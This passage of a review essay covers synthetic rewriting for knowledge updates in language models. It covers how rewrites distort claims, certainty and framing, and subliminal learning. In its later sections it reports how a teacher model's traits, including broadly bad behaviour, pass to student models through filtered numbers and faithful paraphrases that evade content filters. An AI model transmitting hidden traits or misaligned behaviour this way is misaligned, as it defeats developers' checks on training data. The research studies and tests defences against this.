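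One of Yang and colleagues' simulations used 100 entities and p = 0.03, which gives λ = 3, ρ ≈ 0.06 and C ≈ 0.88, so around a tenth of the relations can't be reached however much text the rewriter produces. Similarly, if the reporter didn't say which councillor changed her mind, the model can't learn her name from any number of faithful rewrites.

The formula closely fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. This is only weak evidence for the ceiling, because a mixture of exponentials can fit many curves that rise and then slow down. The formula also assumes that the rewriter connects entities only through relations in the source. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about councils and libraries, so it could add a link that the source lacks. The ceiling therefore applies to a perfectly faithful rewriter, and a real one could exceed it by adding claims that are not in the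 source.

### More kinds of text

EntiGraph's texts are all analyses of how things relate. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had the rewriter vary the kind of text as well. The rewriter first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting historical events on a timeline, drawing an analogy or testing oneself, and then applies each strategy to the document separately. In one version, the developer also tells the rewriter what sort of test the model will face.

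Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles that contained the answers to 3,449 obscure factual questions. Each method of rewriting produced about 4 billion words:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.42% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.92% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.87% |
| Active Reading | 66.25% |

With every method, most of the answers to a sample of 100 questions had appeared by the time the rewriter had produced 75 passages per article, so the other methods didn't do worse simply because they left out the answers. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its passages were more varied, and those passages did share less wording with one another than the other methods' did. However, Llama's pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so some of the improvement may have come from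 strengthening half-learned facts rather than learning new ones.

Active Reading also gives the rewriter more influence over the training text, because the rewriter decides what is worth studying in a document as well as how to word it. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned that decision to people by writing seven prompts, based on research into how people learn, and using them for every document. The rewriter explains the key concepts, makes a mind map, works out implications, writes difficult questions with answers, produces a case study, writes a discussion between two readers and explains the text as a teacher would. The prompts require it to keep strictly to the source, though it is hard to see how it could write a case study of a short article without adding some details.

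On the QuALITY documents, SPA reached 57.03 percent, compared with 51.75 percent for Active Reading with the same rewriter. When Tang and colleagues looked at five of the documents separately, many of the strategies the rewriter had devised for Active Reading helped very little or made the model worse. SPA beat EntiGraph's original result by less than one point, but with a weaker rewriter that cost about a fiftieth as much.

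Plain rephrasing did much better on shorter texts. Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own synthetic versions of 200 Wikipedia passages. Accuracy rose from 31.31 percent to 86.86 percent with plain rephrasing and to 91.27 percent with SPA. A short news report is more like one of those passages than like a science-fiction story, so rephrasing might be enough for many updates. But this experiment used about 4,000 synthetic tokens per source token.

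Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, compared rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading and synthetic questions and answers on QuALITY, using up to 700 million tokens. With all four methods, accuracy leveled off below that of retrieval. They then trained a model on half questions with explained answers and half Active Reading documents. Its accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens, where it reached 67.0 percent. Giving the rewriter a question to focus on for each document made the documents' topics more varied and raised accuracy to 68.2 percent.

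Han and colleagues think the model learns mainly facts from the documents, while the questions also train it to recall them. Questions about unrelated medical records still helped the model learn from documents about the QuALITY stories, though questions about the stories helped more. This fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that ways of answering carry over from one set of facts to another.

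### Comparison with retrieval

Retrieval uses the reporter's own words and needs no rewriter, so a developer who wants to use only human text has good reason to prefer it if it works as well. These are the results on QuALITY for models with 8 billion weights:

| Method | Tested by | Rewriter | Synthetic tokens | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with retrieval instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
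| EntiGraph | Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 455 million | 56.22% | 60.35% |
| Active Reading | Tang and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 455 million | 51.75% | – |
| SPA | Tang and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 455 million | 57.03% | – |
| Mixed training with focused documents | Han and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | up to 700 million | 68.2% | 65.3% |

Mixed training's lead of more than eleven points over SPA comes partly from differences between the experiments. Han and colleagues started from a later version of Llama that already followed instructions, and they asked the questions differently. Retrieval also scored about five points higher in their experiment than in the one by Yang and colleagues.

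EntiGraph provided about 80 percent of the improvement that retrieval did. Mixed training beat retrieval in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark that Han and colleagues tried. The exception was Qwen3 8B on questions about company finances. Across all six, mixed training had an average relative advantage of 2.6 percent over retrieval.

In these experiments, both Lin and colleagues and Tang and colleagues gave the untrained model the right document, as a perfect search would, rather than testing a full retrieval system. The model scored 65.85 percent on the obscure Wikipedia questions, about the same as Active Reading. On questions about company filings it scored 44.36 percent, compared with 26.83 percent for Active Reading. On the 200 Wikipedia passages it scored 91.38 percent, almost the same as SPA.

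These comparisons probably make retrieval look weaker than it would be for a modern chatbot. In the EntiGraph experiment, the search system found the right article for 99.63 percent of the questions, so the small model's mistakes came mostly from poor reading comprehension. GPT-4 answered 86.09 percent of the same questions correctly when it had the document. Adding retrieval to the EntiGraph model raised its accuracy to 62.60 percent, and Han and colleagues got their best results on all six tests by combining training with retrieval.

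### Whether a stronger rewriter helps

A developer worried about outside influence might want to use a weak rewriter, or have the model write its own training text. The evidence on how much this would reduce accuracy is mixed.

Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight model scored 66.25 percent after training on Active Reading text it had written itself, but 62.26 percent after training on text written by a 70-billion-weight model. The larger model also learned better from its own text. They suggest that a model may learn best from writing close to its existing level of knowledge and understanding.

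Han and colleagues, however, found that a larger rewriter produced more useful synthetic documents. Replacing an 8-billion-weight rewriter with a 70-billion-weight one improved the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model by an average of 4.5 percent across three kinds of synthetic document, with the largest gain from Active Reading. The gain from synthetic questions and answers was only 0.1 percent. Tang and colleagues also found that a better rewriter helped. With 27 million tokens of SPA text, accuracy was 52.26 percent when gpt-oss-120b was the rewriter and 55.49 percent with GPT-4o.

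The difference may come from the kind of material. Lin and colleagues tested short facts from Wikipedia, which a small model can restate easily. The QuALITY documents include long stories, and a rewriter that misunderstands the plot can't explain it well. Lee and colleagues also found that the choice of rewriter made little difference to a model's accuracy on facts stated in its documents. A modest rewriter may therefore be good enough for most news, but perhaps not for a long court judgment.

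### How much of the update is machine-written

Larger models need less synthetic text. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on their best mixture and estimated how much synthetic text each would need to match retrieval on QuALITY. The model with 14 billion weights would need 102 times as many tokens as the source contains, and the model with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as many. Both figures are extrapolations from curves fitted to runs of up to 88 million tokens, roughly 50 times the source, and the estimate for the smallest model goes very far beyond the data.

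The machine-written share follows directly from these ratios. If a developer uses m synthetic tokens for every source token and also includes the source once, the machine-written share is m/(m + 1), leaving aside replay data:

| Update | Synthetic tokens per source token | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| WRAP's equal mixture | 1 | 50% |
| Ten paraphrases of each passage, of about the same length | 10 | 90.9% |
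| Mixed training, 14 billion weights | 102 | 99.0% |
| EntiGraph | 350 | 99.7% |
| Mixed training, 1.7 billion weights | 813 | 99.9% |

The figure for EntiGraph assumes that the developer adds the source to the synthetic corpus, but Yang and colleagues left it out, so their update contained no human-written text apart from replay data. Including the 1.3 million original tokens once would hardly change the proportion. To make the update half human-written, a developer would have to repeat them 350 times, and the rewriting was supposed to replace such repetition.

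Replay data makes the machine-written share of an update look lower. Han and colleagues used 10 percent replay data, which leaves about 90 percent of the update machine-written. When Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, they mixed in much more general text because they found that this helped a model learn many more facts at once. They trained their final model on a trillion synthetic tokens and a trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, so only half of the training text came from the rewriter.

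But replay data usually contains nothing about the new facts, and if it comes from a recent web crawl, some of it will also be machine-written. In the EntiGraph experiment, all the training text about the new facts was machine-written. At that experiment's ratio of synthetic to source text, a 300-word report on the library vote would become about 105,000 words of machine-written text, and the model would train on none of the reporter's sentences.

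## How rewriting changes what the human text says

If the training text contains none of the reporter's sentences, the updated model can learn about the library vote only from the rewriter's versions. The rewriter may leave out part of her report, change a claim or add one. Several recent studies have found such changes by comparing the two texts.

### Essays edited by people and by models

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) began by asking 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40 percent of their essay, or none of it, and the rest relied on it heavily.

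GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users of the chatbot than among people who wrote unaided. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs. Light users wrote essays much like those of the unaided group.

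Random assignment determined who could use the chatbot, but not who used it heavily. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral essay without it.

The second part of the study avoids this problem because it starts from finished human drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model followed five separate instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, and expand it.

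The researchers measured how far each revision's embedding was from the draft's. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions mostly moved them further, and all three models moved them in roughly the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. In general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and used more emotional words, both positive and negative.

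For training data, the shared direction of the changes is more worrying than how far they move the text from the original. If a rewriter's mistakes were random, twenty versions of an essay would contain different mistakes, and the updated model would probably be trained on the correct claim more often than on any one error. If the mistakes are all biased in the same direction, adding more versions reinforces them.

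On these essays, the models leaned toward supporting self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for them because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to revise the grammar, Claude wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion.

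Most grammar edits changed much less than that. On one embedding measure, they moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's comments, and by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. But the comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models may have changed the content partly because the expert had suggested it. Abdulhai and colleagues' "minimal" edit instruction also asked the model to rewrite the essay, so the large changes it produced are weak evidence about truly minimal editing.

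Huber and Niklaus (2025) used some of the same essays in *CLEAR* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked models to improve argumentative texts and concluded that the models made the texts more focused without changing their meaning. Two reviewers compared originals and rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79 percent of the time.

Some of their other results are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Rewriting reduced the number of premises, or sentences that give a reason for a claim, by an average of 4.9 to 8.9 in the self-driving essays and 2.5 in another set of student essays. Huber and Niklaus think this is mostly because the models merged sentences. In a typical self-driving essay, Llama 3.1 merged sentences between five and eight times and deleted less than one. Their program classifies whole sentences, so it counts two reasons joined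 in one sentence as a single premise. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't check whether each reason survived the merging. When they read a sample of the rewrites, they also found that Llama had invented references in essays that originally cited sources.

Average sentiment moved slightly toward neutral, from 13.2 to 11.4 on a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). This is compatible with the increase in emotional words that Abdulhai and colleagues found, because added positive and negative words can cancel out.

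The two studies disagree about how much rewriting changes meaning, partly because they measure it differently. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings, which respond to style as well as content, so they may overstate how much the arguments changed. Huber and Niklaus measured average tone and counted premises, which would miss a reversed reason like the one in Claude's grammar edit, so they may understate it. Neither team counted how many individual claims changed.

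Editing essays also differs from generating training data, because someone who asks for a better essay invites changes to the argument, whereas a developer would normally ask the rewriter to keep to the source. The experiments suggest that a model trained on softened or reversed arguments would probably learn some of them, but neither study trained a model on the rewritten essays or measured the size of that effect.

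### Claims the author never made

A method like EntiGraph gives the rewriter more freedom than an editor has, because it asks how things in a document relate even if the author never related them. Suppose the reporter's whole article is:

> The council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the town library in June. The library has the town's only public computers. The council expects the closure to save $200,000 a year.

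The rewriter might connect the council's decision with the computers and write, "Unless the town gets public computers somewhere else, it will have none once the library closes." This is a valid deduction, since it must be true if the article is. Yang and colleagues allow only this kind of addition in their mathematical model of rewriting.

When asked about the council and the savings, the rewriter might write, "The council closed the library to save money." The article mentions a saving but gives no motive, and the council might have voted for closure because the building was unsafe. The rewriter would be making a plausible guess based on the reasons councils usually have in its training text.

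The rewriter might also write, "Most residents now have internet access at home, so few people will miss the computers." Nothing in the article supports this. The rewriter added it from its own knowledge, which could be wrong about this town or out of date. The sentence also makes the closure seem less harmful, so it could influence the updated model's opinions as well as its knowledge.

A developer can check the deduction against the article and keep it without adding outside claims. But the deduction needs its opening "unless" clause. Without it, the sentence implies that nobody will provide other computers, which the article doesn't support. The guess about the council's motive is harder to catch because it reads like a deduction, and a person checking the text may make the same guess without noticing.

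Claims that a rewriter adds can improve a text. Maini and colleagues suggested that the rewriter in the WRAP experiment corrected common misconceptions. If so, it replaced some false human claims with true ones. That would suit a developer who only wanted accuracy, but one who wanted the new claims to come from people would have to reject the corrections, because the older model supplied them.

This probably happens more often when a developer asks for more text. The three sentences about the library support only a few useful deductions, so a rewriter that must produce hundreds of words for every word of the article will have to repeat those deductions or find something else to write.

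### Whether factual text is safer

Rewriting can also change what news reports say, though their mostly factual content may give a rewriter less room than arguments do. Factual claims express a degree of certainty, and Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that models often change it. In one example, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a chest X-ray, and Qwen3's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

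Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. The table gives the share of rewrites in which certainty changed:

| Rewriter | Scientific findings, paraphrased | Scientific findings, rewritten as news | Radiology findings, paraphrased |
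|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% |

Most of the models raised the certainty of claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on the scientific findings. By the same measure, human-written news reports about these findings changed the certainty in 23.9 percent of cases. The journalists were not trying to produce close rewrites, so the comparison is rough.

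Larger models still often changed the certainty of findings when rewriting them as news, and they were not always better than smaller models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7 percent of cases, less often than Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1 percent, slightly more often than its smallest version.

These percentages depend on judging which text is more certain, which people find difficult. In a validation test, 129 annotators agreed only weakly with one another, but the judging model agreed with their average opinion more closely than a typical annotator did.

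Paraphrasing changed the certainty of radiology findings less often than that of scientific findings, which gives some support to the view that factual text is safer. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may replace a general scientific claim with a familiar phrasing from its training text, which it can't do as easily for an observation about one patient. Local news resembles radiology reports in this respect. However, the researchers found no meaningful correlation when they tested a related idea, that models strengthen claims they already treat as true.

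Certainty also changed less often when models rewrote or summarized longer texts. It changed in 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the claims in academic abstracts and 2.0 to 5.0 percent of the sentences in radiology reports. But in the abstracts, certainty increased 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as it decreased. Belem and colleagues treat these results as initial evidence because they had not checked the comparisons of longer texts against human judgments.

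In the library article, this kind of change would turn "the council expects the closure to save $200,000" into "the closure will save $200,000". If enough rewrites did this, the updated model could learn the council's forecast as a fact.

A summary or rewrite can also be accurate but give a different impression of what matters. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares 27 systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with summaries written by people. For an article about South Africa, the human summary reported that sellers had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One system instead described a "growing scandal" over meat products, which could also be true but influences how readers feel about the news.

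Three GPT models labeled each summary as framed (pushing a particular interpretation) or not. Pastorino and Moosavi then adjusted the results using 320 expert-labeled summaries. People framed about 53 percent of their summaries of political news and 31 percent of those about health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many exceeded it for health and science. The models included GPT-4 and other systems that are now old. A full-length paraphrase would probably change the emphasis less, because fitting an article into one sentence forces a choice of emphasis.

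The evidence that models give news a political slant is weaker. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarize 1,000 articles labeled left, center or right. They told the models to be faithful, but Gemini 3 Pro's labels for the summaries matched the articles' labels only 38 to 44 percent of the time. Most errors across the experiment, which also included deliberately slanted summaries, were toward the center.

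The mismatch between Gemini's judgments of the summaries and the articles' labels suggests that models remove political slant, but much of it may come from the labels themselves. When the nine models classified the original articles, even the best matched the labels only 48 percent of the time. Gemini's judgments therefore can't show clearly how much summarizing changed the slant.

If rewriting does move text toward the center, it would still influence the updated model. If people's attitudes had changed since the last update and the rewriter made their articles sound neutral, the model might learn what happened but not what people now thought about it.

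### What fidelity checks catch

Developers can compare rewrites with their sources and discard the bad ones. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a rewriting method with several such checks. Its developers rewarded the rewriter for faithfulness during training, partly to keep out invented content and the rewriter's own knowledge. They then tested it on 1,000 documents, where the rephrasings averaged 0.94 for similarity to the originals. For versions in a new format, a classifier judged faithfulness and another program measured named-entity recall, the share of the original's names that were kept.

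Like the embedding check on WRAP, the similarity score would probably miss a small change in meaning, such as "may save money" becoming "will save money". Named-entity recall measures only omissions, so adding a claim about residents' internet access wouldn't lower it. A classifier that compares individual claims could catch that addition, but it would need to distinguish a plausible guess from a valid deduction.

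Human checks of rewrites can also be too lenient for knowledge updates. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewriting shortened entertainment articles from an average of 231 words to 139, and the rewrites' average score for retaining named entities was only 0.52. The researchers read ten of the rewrites and judged that nine preserved the key facts well enough for their experiment. That standard was probably reasonable for comparing how models judge news, but in a knowledge update, the model may never learn the details that the rewriter leaves out.

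A text can pass a strict factual check and still have a slant. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model write 540 slanted versions of 60 news articles. The model was allowed to change evaluative words, alter how prominently a sentence presented the person or group responsible, or reorder the information, but not to add, remove or alter facts. All 540 versions passed the factual checks.

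In the library article, the rewriter could call the closure "overdue", drop the council from a sentence by writing "the library will close", or put the savings first and the computers last. A check for only the vote, the computers and the $200,000 would find all three in each version.

Liu then asked three other models to identify the slant and rewrite the articles neutrally without seeing the originals. Their rewrites scored about 0.84 for preserving facts but reversed only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the slanted edits. Even when a model correctly identified the kind and direction of the slant, it reversed only 7.1 percent. Reordered information was the hardest to reverse.

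That measure may be too strict, because an article can be neutral without returning to its original order. Liu also introduced the slant deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary paraphrases are slanted. It does suggest that developers shouldn't rely on a second model to remove a slant the first one added.

More careful instructions reduce some of these changes. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. With all three instructions, the average share of paraphrases that changed the certainty of a scientific finding fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. For findings rewritten as news, it fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent.

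The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common. This balance could help an update more than the modest fall in their total, because a model trained on many versions of a claim, some too confident and some too cautious, might learn roughly the right degree of certainty. Testing this would require training a model on the rewrites, which Belem and colleagues did not do.

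## How a rewriter's traits can pass through faithful paraphrases

Even if a developer discards every rewrite that changes a claim, its certainty or its emphasis, the updated model still trains on the rewriter's choice of words. Recent experiments suggest that this choice alone can pass on some of the rewriter's traits. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student model acquires a trait of a teacher model from teacher-written data that doesn't mention the trait.

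### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the best-known experiment on trait transfer between models in 2025 (summarized by Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*). The researchers told a teacher model in its system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) that it loved owls. They had it write sequences of numbers and discarded any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers, without the system prompt. This student picked owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

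Computer code and step-by-step math solutions also transmitted preferences. A teacher fine-tuned to behave badly in many situations passed that behavior on to its student through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation for models that start from the same weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe it, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + εd the teacher's weights, where d is the change that gave the teacher its trait and ε is small. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJd, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to a small change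 in each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction εJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

d · εJᵀJd = ε‖Jd‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, a small step toward the teacher's output never moves the student against the change that produced the trait, and usually moves it partly in the same direction, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the overlap between its step and that change could be positive, negative or zero.

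*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues showed something similar in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs. A student trained only on the three extra outputs recognized more than half of the test digits, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

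The argument doesn't fully explain the owl experiment. It covers one small step toward the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the owl student took many steps on sampled text. The owl teacher also had the same weights as the student, so d was zero, and only the system prompt made it behave differently.

### Paraphrases from a model told to love dolphins

A knowledge update uses sentences rather than random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases could also transmit a preference. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 varied sentences that avoided animals, such as an explanation of how microscopes magnify small objects. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. In the system prompt, the researchers told it to love a particular animal and to imbue its answers with that love, but in the request they demanded a faithful paraphrase and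 said its views on the content were irrelevant. For comparison, GPT-4.1 nano also paraphrased the sentences with no system prompt.

Another model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed refusals, comments on the task and any paraphrase containing words associated with the animal. A second judge rechecked the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected about 2 percent of those the first had accepted.

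The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 pairs of requests and paraphrases for ten epochs. They asked each model 50 questions about its favorite animal, repeating each question 200 times, and compared models trained on the animal-loving rewriter's paraphrases with those trained on the neutral rewriter's.

They also tried sentences that insulted the animal. The rewriter told to love dolphins now had to paraphrase claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how much more often its students chose the animal than the neutral rewriter's students did:

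| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Paraphrases of insults about the animals passed on the rewriter's preference about as well as paraphrases of sentences about microscopes. Gisler and colleagues checked whether the animal-loving rewriter had softened the insults. A second judge and a manual check found only seven softened or reversed paraphrases about dolphins and two about eagles, less than half a percent of the accepted ones. The researchers also looked for suggestive words in the unrelated paraphrases. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin set and once in the neutral set. Each use fitted its sentence, and four extra occurrences in 10,000 paraphrases are unlikely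 to matter.

This result depends on the neutral rewriter, because fine-tuning can change a model's preferences even when the teacher has none to pass on. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports unexpected changes of this kind. Gisler and colleagues gave both rewriters the same sentences and used the same filters and training for their students, so these can't explain the difference between the students.

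The results with the neutral rewriter also rule out the possibility that students chose dolphins simply because they had read about them so often. After training on its paraphrases of the insults, students chose dolphins 34.4 percent of the time, up from 31.8 percent, and eagles 13.5 percent of the time, down from 14.0 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that faithful paraphrases can carry a trait, but its conditions were unusually favorable to transmission. The system prompt told the rewriter to put its love for the animal into its answers, which no developer would do in a knowledge update. Only two of the five animals produced strong results. A liking for dolphins is also much simpler than a political outlook. GPT-4.1 nano was both rewriter and student, and under the theory, transmission is most likely when the two are the same model.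 Humans did not check the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may remain.

The training also differed from a knowledge update. Each student received the original sentence in its input and learned to produce the paraphrase. In continued pretraining, the model would train on the paraphrase as an ordinary document and learn its content.

Blank and colleagues replicated the basic result with a different model. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to love tigers and had it paraphrase a public set of instructions and answers. A student copy of the model trained on these paraphrases picked up the preference. Paraphrasing may also fail to remove a trait from data that already carries it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tested rewording as a defense, and students still acquired the trait in many configurations.

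### What the student picks up

Blank and colleagues think the student mostly learns a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that, when added to these activations, pushes the model toward some behavior, such as talking about cats.

To find the vector behind a system prompt, the researchers gave a model the same number requests with "You love cats" in its prompt and with a neutral prompt, then averaged the difference in activations. To test whether this vector was responsible for the transmission, they subtracted it from a teacher that still had the cat prompt, and the teacher's numbers no longer passed on the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, the numbers did pass on the preference.

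Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the shift in that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. The tiger paraphrases gave similar results.

This suggests how numbers can transmit a liking for cats. The vector makes the model more likely to mention cats, but it also changes which numbers the model tends to write, in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the mentions of cats and leaves the pattern in the numbers. A student with the same internal representations can reproduce that pattern by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats.

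The account also helps predict which preferences will spread. Across 16 animals, students generally learned preferences for those whose vectors most changed the original model's preference when added directly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preference, and students learned none of these four preferences. A rewriter's trait might therefore be more likely to spread if a single direction in the model represents it well, which may or may not be true of political attitudes.

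A rewriter's ordinary values come from its training, not a system prompt, but most research on subliminal learning uses prompts or steering vectors, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes. Blank and colleagues, however, fine-tuned one teacher on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats. After nine passes through the data, its student named cats 19.2 percent of the time. Students of a prompted teacher averaged 67.7 percent, and the original model was at 2.0 percent. Trained-in preferences can therefore spread, though in this case much less than prompted ones.

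### Looking for the wrong trait

A developer might test an updated model for the rewriter's known biases and miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with one trait changed a student's probability of giving each of 30 answers. They tested cities, animals and colors, using several models and kinds of data. A teacher told to love emerald could make its student favor green more than emerald.

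In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, the teacher's own trait gained more than all 29 competing answers in about 25 percent of 900 cases, when chance would give about 3 percent. In the other 678 cases, some other answer gained more. The gains were concentrated among related answers, and in 508 cases an answer from the same group, such as another shade of green, gained more than the teacher's trait. If values behave similarly, a rewriter's support for one policy might show up in the updated model as support for a related one. The experiments didn't test values, and the teacher and student always started as the same model.

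The data also may not be clean even if the student shows no visible change. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover the teacher's system prompt from the data by searching for the prompt that would make the original model most likely to write that data. In theory, the true prompt should have the lowest average loss, because a candidate's average loss on the data is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions under the true prompt and under the candidate. This divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it is zero only if they are identical.

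The researchers couldn't search every possible prompt, so they used an approximate method, which correctly identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number data. The method also worked on some datasets that had produced no subliminal learning in the student. When the researchers changed how the student was trained, for example by adjusting only the part of the network that converts tokens into numbers, some of these students did acquire the trait. A different training method could therefore bring out a trait that an earlier test missed.

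### Whether it matters how many weights change

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone. A language model's weights are arranged in large matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns a correction and adds it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is small, so B and A contain far fewer numbers than W₀. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has about 65,500.

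Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at different LoRA ranks on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. Qwen named cats in 9.5 percent of its answers before training, and in 10.7 percent at rank 2, 39.0 percent at rank 8 and 1.2 percent at rank 256 afterwards. For other animals, the effect peaked at other ranks. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

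One possible explanation is that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning their patterns directly or by becoming more like the teacher. A restricted correction may make the second solution easier to find. With more weights to adjust, the student may be able to learn the patterns without becoming more like the teacher. Nief and colleagues don't establish exactly why a student arrives at one solution rather than the other.

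The effect also depended heavily on context. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50.4 percent of the time at the best rank, but only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the prompt for the test. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested a student without the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Continued pretraining uses plain documents and normally adjusts all the weights, so both findings suggest that subliminal learning would be a minor problem there.

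But Tang, Anand and Paulo show that transmission doesn't require LoRA. They transmitted a preference while adjusting all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model that had only been pretrained. They used plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, which Blank and colleagues couldn't get to work. It needed a much higher learning rate, meaning larger changes to the weights at each step, than the more common Adam. Some of the earlier failures could therefore have come from the training settings.

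Blank and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained students by adjusting all the weights. Animal preferences didn't pass from teacher to student in any of the three models they tried. But when they steered a teacher toward a manner such as talking like a pirate, a student trained on numbers the teacher generated picked up some of that manner, though less than with LoRA.

Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, though adjusting all the weights probably weakens it in chat models of a few billion weights. Gisler and colleagues' result is hard to apply to a real update because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which weights it adjusts. None of these studies continued a large model's pretraining on faithful paraphrases. Such an update could also use hundreds of millions of synthetic tokens instead of 10,000 sentences, which might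 strengthen a weak signal, while replay data might dilute it.

### Transmission between different models

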